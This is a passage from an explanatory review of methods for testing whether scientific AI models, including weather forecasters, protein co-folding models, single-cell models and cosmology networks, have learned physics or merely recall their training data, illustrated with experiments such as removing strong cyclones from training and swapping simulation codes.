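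The most important addition is a positive control. Researchers could train one network to output the true force alongside its forecasts. Once its force outputs are accurate, they would remove that output and fully fine-tune the network in the same way as the ordinary one. If this network also fails to predict forces on new orbits, the fine-tuning procedure is at fault. If it succeeds where the ordinary network fails, the ordinary network probably lacked a usable representation of the force.

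A sudden kick would help to separate Kepler's method from Newton's without any adaptation. Take a planet on a circular orbit and increase its speed by 10% at one moment. Its distance at that moment is still $r$, but its new orbit has a semi-major axis $a$ given by

$$\frac1a = \frac{2-1.1^2}{r}, \qquad a \approx 1.27\,r,$$

and its year becomes 42% longer. A network that computes forces from the latest positions can forecast the new orbit after about three of them. A network that fits one ellipse to its whole history would produce something between the old orbit and the new one until the old positions drop out of its context.

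| Explanation | Linear head on the frozen network | Positive control after full fine-tuning | Forecast after a kick |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network never represented the force | Fails on new stars | Succeeds | Does not settle it |
| Full fine-tuning erased the force | Succeeds on new stars | Fails | Follows the new orbit |
| The network fits ellipses | Reads ellipse parameters better than force | Succeeds | Lies between the two orbits |

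More than one explanation may be true of the same network. The kick is also unlike anything in the training data, so the direction of the forecast error is more informative than its size. Christou and colleagues found that an unfamiliar input can badly disrupt a forecast. They added a second planet that exerted no force on the first, so the first planet's true orbit stayed the same. The plain model, whose training data had never included a second planet, had its error for the first planet rise from 5.5 to 197 squared astronomical units.

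The force scores also need a simple baseline. On one orbit that Christou and colleagues examined, replacing all of a model's force predictions with their average raised the direction score from 0.37 to 0.39, so a model can earn a moderate score by predicting the same force direction at every point.

### Applying the test to sky surveys

The true state of a star or galaxy in a survey is unknown, so theory or simulation has to supply it. With simulated stellar spectra, for example, the state could be temperature, surface gravity, metallicity and the abundance of each element. A tester could create small datasets whose outputs depend only on these quantities, adapt a foundation model to each, and compare its predictions with those of an oracle that receives the quantities directly. The oracle should have realistic uncertainties. Otherwise the model would be penalized for failing to distinguish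 states that the spectra cannot separate, as may have happened with the masses of planets.

The choice of datasets matters because many functions of the state depend almost entirely on one dominant property. In the earlier example, an element's abundance is $a = 0.9m + u$, where $m$ is metallicity and the departure $u$ has variance 0.19. Suppose the outputs are random combinations $\alpha a + \beta m$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ independent and of variance one. On average, metallicity contributes $0.81+1 = 1.81$ to the output variance and the departure only 0.19. A model that represents only metallicity could therefore explain about 90% of the variance and appear to have the right inductive bias. Datasets whose outputs depend only on $u = a - 0.9m$ would show that it does not.

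Real observations can supply part of the test. Two spectra of the same non-variable star come from the same physical state, even if that state is unknown. A tester can adapt a model to labels from a more precise survey and check whether it predicts the same value for both spectra. Pairs that differ in state are harder to find, because they require precise labels for stars that agree in temperature, gravity and metallicity but differ in the abundance of interest.

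A poor score can also mean that the postulated state is wrong. If the state leaves out dust, the test will penalise a model for giving different answers to two spectra that really differ. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only compare a model with a world model that someone has already specified. If the labels are consistent with every candidate state, testing several candidates on the same adapted copies takes little extra computation, because the predictions stay the same and only the grouping of the inputs changes. In Othello, such a comparison showed that the networks grouped boards by their legal moves.

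## Testing predictions beyond the training data and against experiments

Another way to test a model is to give it the same task under conditions outside its training data, for example by asking a weather model to forecast a storm stronger than any it was trained on. A case is informative when physics and the patterns in the training data lead to different predictions. If physics predicts $p$, a pattern in the training data predicts $q$ and the model's typical error is $\sigma$, the case distinguishes the two well when $|p-q|/\sigma$ is well above 1.

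Suppose the wettest 12 hours in a region's training record brought 33 mm of rain, and the winds and humidity on a new day imply 60 mm. If the typical error is 10 mm, the forecast should show whether the model follows the local record or the physics.

### Separating extrapolation from recall

A tester can distinguish extrapolation from recall by measuring how similar each test case is to its nearest training case, grouping the test cases by similarity, and scoring each group separately. An overall score can hide poor extrapolation. Suppose two models face 800 test cases that closely resemble training cases and 200 that don't. If one model gets 90% of each group right, and the other gets all of the first group right but only half of the second, both score 90% overall.

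| | Correct on 800 similar cases | Correct on 200 dissimilar cases | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Model B | 78% | 68% | 76% |

Model A probably relies much more on recall. But dissimilar cases may also be harder or have noisier labels, so the tester should score two other methods on the same groups. One copies the answer from the nearest training case, which shows how well recall alone performs. The other is an established physics-based method, whose score should fall on the dissimilar cases only if they are harder or have noisier labels.

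A test beyond the training data must use conditions that were also absent from the model's pretraining data. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) warns that many climate foundation models were trained on simulations of future climates. A future scenario that the tester assumes is new may therefore resemble data used to train the model.

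The result also depends on how the tester measures similarity to the training data, as experiments with weather models show. A storm can be unprecedented for its location but ordinary for its type.

### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

FourCastNet is a neural network that forecasts global weather six hours ahead, then uses each forecast as the input for the next. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained it on altered versions of the 1979–2015 data. They measured a cyclone's strength by its central pressure in hectopascals (hPa), which is lower in stronger storms. In the tropics, a pressure below 988 hPa roughly marks Category 3–5 cyclones in ERA5, and they used 970 hPa as the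 threshold for Category 5.

They trained five copies of the network on each dataset and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, running each forecast from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| All data | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| 25% of the data removed at random, with all strong cyclones kept | About as accurate |
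| The 25% of the data with strong tropical cyclones removed | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean basin only | Much better in that basin than with removal everywhere, and below 970 hPa for many storms |

The random removal, a matched control, shows that having less data did not cause the failure. When forecasts began with a cyclone stronger than any in the reduced training set, the network predicted that it would weaken. Yet this network matched the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the strongest cyclones, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

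The reduced training set still contained pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour. The network had therefore been trained on low pressures, but not on the relation between pressure, wind and moisture in a strong tropical cyclone.

Sun and colleagues conclude that FourCastNet cannot extrapolate from weaker cyclones to stronger ones. Their experiment supports this, but missing information could also contribute to the failure. The network receives only 20 variables on a grid with cells about 28 km wide at the equator, which may be too little to infer from weak storms how a strong one intensifies. Testing a physics-based model limited to the same grid would help to show how much of the failure comes from the network's learning and how much from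 the limited data.

In the single-basin tests, FourCastNet could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another, even though its inputs implicitly reveal location. But its training data included equally strong cyclones from other basins, so it did not have to extrapolate to stronger ones.

The team also checked a physical law. Above the layer of air slowed by the surface, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

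$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV,$$

where $g$ is gravity, $Z$ the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the centre, $V$ the wind speed around it, and $f$ a factor for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure difference, and the right side combines the centrifugal and Coriolis effects. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts broke this balance whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones. A network can therefore forecast a cyclone's strength fairly well with inconsistent winds and pressures, and enforcing the balance might not help it extrapolate. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* reports that storms generated by two other AI models, Aurora and Pangu-Weather, did not always satisfy such constraints either.

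### The 2024 Dubai storm

In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, according to ERA5. The highest total for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, which looks like extrapolation.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that the models did not extrapolate from weaker local storms. The models could have learned from storms of the same type elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, which had brought up to 126 mm of precipitation in 12 hours. The researchers call this translocation.

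Researchers capped rainfall at 30 mm for storms elsewhere that resembled the Dubai storm, then trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, though it still predicted the storm's winds and pressure pattern correctly. Its global accuracy hardly changed across 72 other forecasts. These results indicate that GraphCast applies what it learns in one region to others.

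The experiment is weaker evidence against GraphCast's ability to extrapolate, because the team kept the heavier storms with their original winds and humidity but lowered their rainfall. This taught GraphCast that rain stops increasing at 30 mm. Even a model that had learned a general relation between moisture and rain, and could extrapolate it, would have learned this false limit. Retraining from scratch without the heavier storms would be a cleaner test, but very expensive.

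Sun and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tested, that similar storms from different regions may lie close together in the model's representations. If so, forecasting the Dubai storm would be interpolation between familiar cases, even though the rainfall was unprecedented for its location.

Their other results show that underestimates can have causes other than a failure to extrapolate. For five storms of this type with 90–100 mm of rain, GraphCast predicted only 30–60 mm five days ahead, although its training data included heavier storms. A third model, FuXi, predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The storm was equally rare in both forecasts, so the difference probably comes from smoothing, which increases with lead time. When the location of heavy rain is uncertain, a model can reduce its average error by predicting moderate rain over a wider area.

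Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) report a more positive result for StormGen, a rainfall generator, in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. They withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, then gave StormGen the first hours of each one and a general instruction to produce an extreme storm. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and peak intensity.

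That test separates storms by their combination of duration and intensity, so the training data could still include storms that were as long but less intense, and others that were as intense but shorter. Part of the model's success may therefore come from combining familiar values. To check this, researchers could withhold every storm above a certain intensity, whatever its duration.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

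Single events can mislead, so in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on every local record in a year. They defined records separately for each grid cell and calendar month, using data from 1979–2017. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020, though one heatwave can produce many records in neighbouring cells. HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, had smaller errors on these events than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly all lead times. The further a temperature exceeded the old heat record, the more the AI models underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

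Scoring only the cases where a record occurred can favour a model that forecasts too many records, because it ignores false alarms. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, therefore compared several scores on forecasts for 2022. HRES generally did best when they scored only the cases where a record occurred. When they also penalised false alarms, Aurora generally did best, and at longer lead times HRES did worse than all three AI models.

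| Records | Model | Share missed | Share of forecast records that were false alarms | Records forecast per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

Biegert and colleagues attribute the pattern to a difference in what the models predict. AI models are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely a record, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. After recalibration, the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less.

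But predicting the average does not explain why the AI models underestimate records by more than HRES does. Let $m$ be the best average forecast and $y = m + e$ the actual weather. An ideal simulation of one possible outcome is $f = m + e'$, where $e'$ is random and independent of $e$. Among days with the same actual weather $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}(f \mid y) = \mathbb{E}(m \mid y),$$

so on average both forecasts fall short of a record by the same amount. For heat, HRES may have an advantage because it forecasts too many records. For cold and wind it forecasts about the right number, yet Zhang and colleagues found that it had less bias there as well.

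The remaining explanations are that the forecasts are capped near the training record or that they are smoothed more than the uncertainty justifies. A cap is compatible with the finding that the models contain similar information, because if a model's forecasts level off near the old record but still rank the days correctly, recalibration can correct the underestimate. Plotting the bias for values below and above the old record would help distinguish the two explanations, since only a cap should produce a bend at the record.

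Newer models have also improved forecasts of tropical cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that an AI model called FGN predicted storm positions better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. However, the peak winds it predicted were still too weak. This error may come partly from ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds, and FGN's wind strengths stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on better data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model, WeatherNext Cyclones, that also learned from a database of historical cyclones. For storms in 2023–2025, its predictions of track, intensity and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. Better training data can therefore correct much of the weakness, but neither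 study removed strong cyclones from training, so neither tests extrapolation.

### Idealised disturbances

Researchers can also give a weather model a situation that never occurs in nature but whose outcome they know from theory. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from the average atmosphere $\bar x$ for a season, which is smoother than any real day. The model $N$ would normally change this state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

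$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \big[N(\bar x) - \bar x\big] + f.$$

With no disturbance and no added forcing $f$, the atmosphere stays at $\bar x$ forever. Any change after the researchers add a local disturbance is therefore the model's response to it.

Hakim and Masanam found that a local disturbance in the model did not have the immediate global effect they had expected. Physics limits how fast a disturbance can spread, but the model's design includes no such limit. In one experiment, they lowered the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface in one area and left the air at rest. The wind first blew towards the low, reaching about 5 metres per second after an hour. It then turned clockwise, and after six hours it blew almost parallel to the height contours, as the Earth's rotation requires. In another experiment, they placed low-pressure areas of different strengths in the subtropical Atlantic. Only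 those deeper than about 5 hPa grew into hurricanes. When they removed all water vapour, a low that had previously grown rapidly now decayed.

These are good tests because a model cannot pass them by copying a familiar weather map. It could still pass by combining local patterns it had seen separately, such as wind turning around a low and storms weakening in dry air, so the tests are not decisive. Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies but did not run a physics-based model for comparison. *Results from Idealized Testing of Machine Learning Atmosphere Models* repeated and extended the tests on several AI models. All of them moved towards the correct balance of wind and pressure, but most produced physically unrealistic features in other tests.

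AI models fail more consistently when the change to the starting conditions is tiny. In physics-based models, such changes grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two (the "butterfly effect"). *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) found that no AI model it tested reproduced this growth, although the models behaved much like physics-based ones when the initial changes were large. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same weakness in four recent models. A model can therefore be accurate for several days without reproducing the process that limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

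Another test is to correct one variable and check whether the others improve. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, let four AI models run freely for 30 days, until their forecasts no longer matched the real weather. For the next 30 days they replaced one variable, such as temperature, with its true values every six hours. Their measure of the benefit to the other variables was 52% for Prithvi WxC, 46% for Aurora, 43% for FourCastNet V2 and 21% for GraphCast. A model that has learned physics should improve, because temperature differences drive winds, but so should a purely statistical model, because temperature and wind are correlated throughout the training data. The experiment therefore shows that a model has learned how the variables are related, but not whether the relation would hold in a different climate.

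*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of NeuralGCM, which combines learned components with a conventional solver for the equations of air motion. The researchers warmed the model's sea surface by up to 4 °C, whereas natural variation from year to year rarely exceeds 2 °C in most regions. The changes in global temperature and rainfall resembled those in physics-based climate models, but the warming of the upper atmosphere differed. Because the solver contains known physics, the resemblance can't be credited to the learned components alone.

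### Altering a protein's binding site

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2, Chai-1 and Protenix predict the joint three-dimensional structure of a protein and a ligand, the small molecule that binds to it. Many drugs are ligands, so these models could help to find new drugs. A model could place a ligand by computing the forces between the molecules, or by reproducing where similar ligands sit in similar proteins in its training data.

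A researcher can tell these explanations apart by changing the protein's sequence. Replacing the amino acids that hold the ligand with glycine, which has almost no side chain, removes most of the contacts. Replacing them with bulky amino acids fills the pocket. Either change should stop the ligand from binding in the same way, but a model that relies on recall may leave it in place because the rest of the protein still resembles proteins in the training data. As a control, the researcher can change the same number of amino acids on the protein's surface, far from the pocket, which should have little effect on binding.

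A co-folding model has to place a ligand somewhere even if the ligand wouldn't bind at all, so position alone is not a fair measure. The model's confidence should fall too if the ligand wouldn't bind. Boltz-2 also predicts how strongly a ligand binds, so the test can check binding more directly.

The model may also still place the ligand in the ruined pocket because it had few examples of failed binding to learn from, since experimental structures of proteins with ligands come from pairs that did bind. If the model moves the ligand, it may have recognised that the altered pocket resembles other proteins without this ligand. Recall is less likely to match laboratory measurements of binding for a series of single changes, some harmful and some harmless.

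Grouping test structures by their similarity to the training data is useful, but it needs at least two measures, one for the protein's pocket and one for the ligand and its position. A new protein can have a familiar pocket, which may in turn hold a new ligand. Researchers should also score the protein and the ligand separately. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) cites a benchmark that found correct ligand placement to be decoupled from accurate protein conformation. A model that puts the ligand in the right place in a wrongly shaped protein is unlikely to have derived the ligand's position from the fit between the two, though a pocket that hardly changes shape could give the same result.

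### Gene perturbations and simple baselines

Single-cell foundation models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in millions of individual cells. Biologists want to use these models to predict the effect of switching off a gene. They can check such predictions in the laboratory, which is a stronger test than collecting more observations.

To see why, consider two genes, $A$ and $B$, with activities measured relative to their averages. In one kind of cell, a third gene $R$ controls both:

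$$A = R + \varepsilon_A, \qquad B = R + \varepsilon_B,$$

where $R$ and the two noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. In another kind of cell, $A$ controls $B$ directly:

$$B = 0.5A + \eta,$$

where $A$ has variance 2 and the independent Gaussian noise $\eta$ has variance 1.5. In both cases $A$ and $B$ have variance 2 and a correlation of 0.5, so measurements of these two genes look identical, however many cells a laboratory collects. But if a researcher lowers $A$ by 2 units, $B$ stays the same on average in the first case and falls by 1 in the second. An experiment can distinguish regulation from co-expression, meaning genes that merely tend to be active together, because it breaks the link between $A$ and its usual causes.

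The same argument applies to attention, the weights that determine how much a transformer uses one gene when processing another. Researchers sometimes interpret a large weight as a sign that one gene regulates the other. A model trained only on measurements of $A$ and $B$ receives the same data in both cases, so it learns the same weights. Measurements of more genes or other cell types may reveal the difference, but the weights do not show whether the model has learned it. A proper test would rank pairs of genes by attention and check whether this ranking predicts the results of switching genes off better than a ranking by correlation does.

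Predictions also need a simple baseline. For two genes switched off together, a natural one adds their separate effects to the normal activity $x_0$:

$$\hat x_{AB} = x_0 + (x_A - x_0) + (x_B - x_0),$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the activities measured after switching off each gene alone. This formula contains no knowledge of how the genes interact, so a model that understands regulation should beat it whenever they do.

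So far, most foundation models have not beaten baselines this simple. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with simple baselines on single and double perturbations, and none of the seven beat the baselines. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple method outperformed the best deep-learning models, though its title indicates that foundation models have some value. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four datasets for a related task, predicting how an unseen group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

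The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says that many benchmarks agree with this result, but that several recent ones use measures on which foundation models do better. It describes the question as open. The choice of measure matters because switching off one gene may leave most others almost unchanged. A model that predicts little change then scores well on an average over all genes, even if it misses the few that respond strongly.

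A model that loses to a linear baseline may still have learned something about gene regulation. Its pretraining data may contain few cells with altered genes, and users often simulate a perturbation by setting one gene's activity to zero in the input, which may look more like a failed measurement than a cell without that gene. Conversely, if many perturbations trigger the same stress response, a model can score well by predicting that response every time. Testers should therefore subtract the average response across perturbations and check whether the model predicts the effects specific to each gene.

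### Simulated universes and artificial sources

Astronomers cannot remove an element from a star or move a galaxy, but they can do so in a simulation. The evidence then depends partly on the simulation, and a network may learn its peculiarities. Researchers can check for this by training on one simulation code and testing on another. Codes share the basic laws governing gravity and gas but use different approximations for processes too small to simulate directly, such as how stars and black holes heat the surrounding gas.

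*Cosmology with one galaxy?* (2023) applies this check to networks that estimate $\Omega_m$, the share of the universe's energy in the form of matter, from the properties of a single galaxy. Each network also reports an uncertainty $\sigma$, and the test computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(\text{estimate} - \text{true value})^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

For Gaussian errors and a correct $\sigma$, about 97.5% of galaxies should have a $\chi^2$ below 5. A network trained on the code Astrid gave these results:

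| Code that produced the test galaxies | Galaxies with $\chi^2$ below 5 |
|---|---|
| Astrid | 98% |
| IllustrisTNG | 83% |
| SIMBA | 67% |
| Magneticum | 62% |

The network's uncertainties are about right for Astrid's own galaxies, but 38% of Magneticum's galaxies fall outside a range that should exclude only 2.5%, so its errors there are often much larger than its stated uncertainties. Networks trained on IllustrisTNG also did not perform well on SIMBA's galaxies, and vice versa.

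The failure may mean that the network relied on artefacts of Astrid, or that its training galaxies did not cover the types that the other codes produce. It's also possible that the relation between a galaxy's properties and $\Omega_m$ depends on how stars and black holes heat gas. In that case, the network would have learned valid physics for Astrid's universe, but astronomers couldn't use it on real galaxies without knowing which code is right.

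Success on two simulation codes is also limited evidence that a network has learned physics. *The CAMELS project* (2023) describes a network that estimates how strongly matter clumps together from maps of all the matter in a region. It worked on both IllustrisTNG and SIMBA but gave biased results on Astrid and Magneticum. The paper's speculative explanation is that the network used complex features, possibly numerical ones, that the first two codes happen to share. As with any invariance test, success is weaker evidence when the codes are similar, and some codes are more alike than others. *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models TNG, SIMBA, ASTRID, and EAGLE* (2025) found that SIMBA's maps of hydrogen gas were the outliers among the four codes.

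In source injection, the researcher adds an artificial star or galaxy of known brightness, size and shape to a real survey image, then runs the survey's software on it as usual. The image keeps its real noise, blur and neighbouring objects, so the researcher doesn't have to simulate the whole observation. This gives a controlled experiment on everything that happens after the light reaches the telescope. A model like AION-1 would also receive a new object map and new catalogue values made from the altered image, so the test would include any errors in them.

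Suppose a researcher injects the same galaxy twice at each of many positions, the second time 10% brighter. If the model's brightness estimate rises by only 4% on average, the estimate reflects 40% of the true change and otherwise relies on what is typical of galaxies. The researcher can also inject galaxies with combinations of properties that are rare in the sky, such as small galaxies with the colours of large ones. A model that estimates size from colour would overestimate the sizes of these galaxies.

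Injecting an artificial galaxy into a survey image cannot show whether a real galaxy with the same mass or age would look like it, because the artificial galaxy's appearance still depends on theory. The model may also react to something artificial, such as an edge that is too smooth. To check for this, researchers can copy a real galaxy from one part of the survey to another with similar blur and depth. If the model's estimates for the copy and the original differ by more than the noise explains, the injection procedure has changed the estimate.
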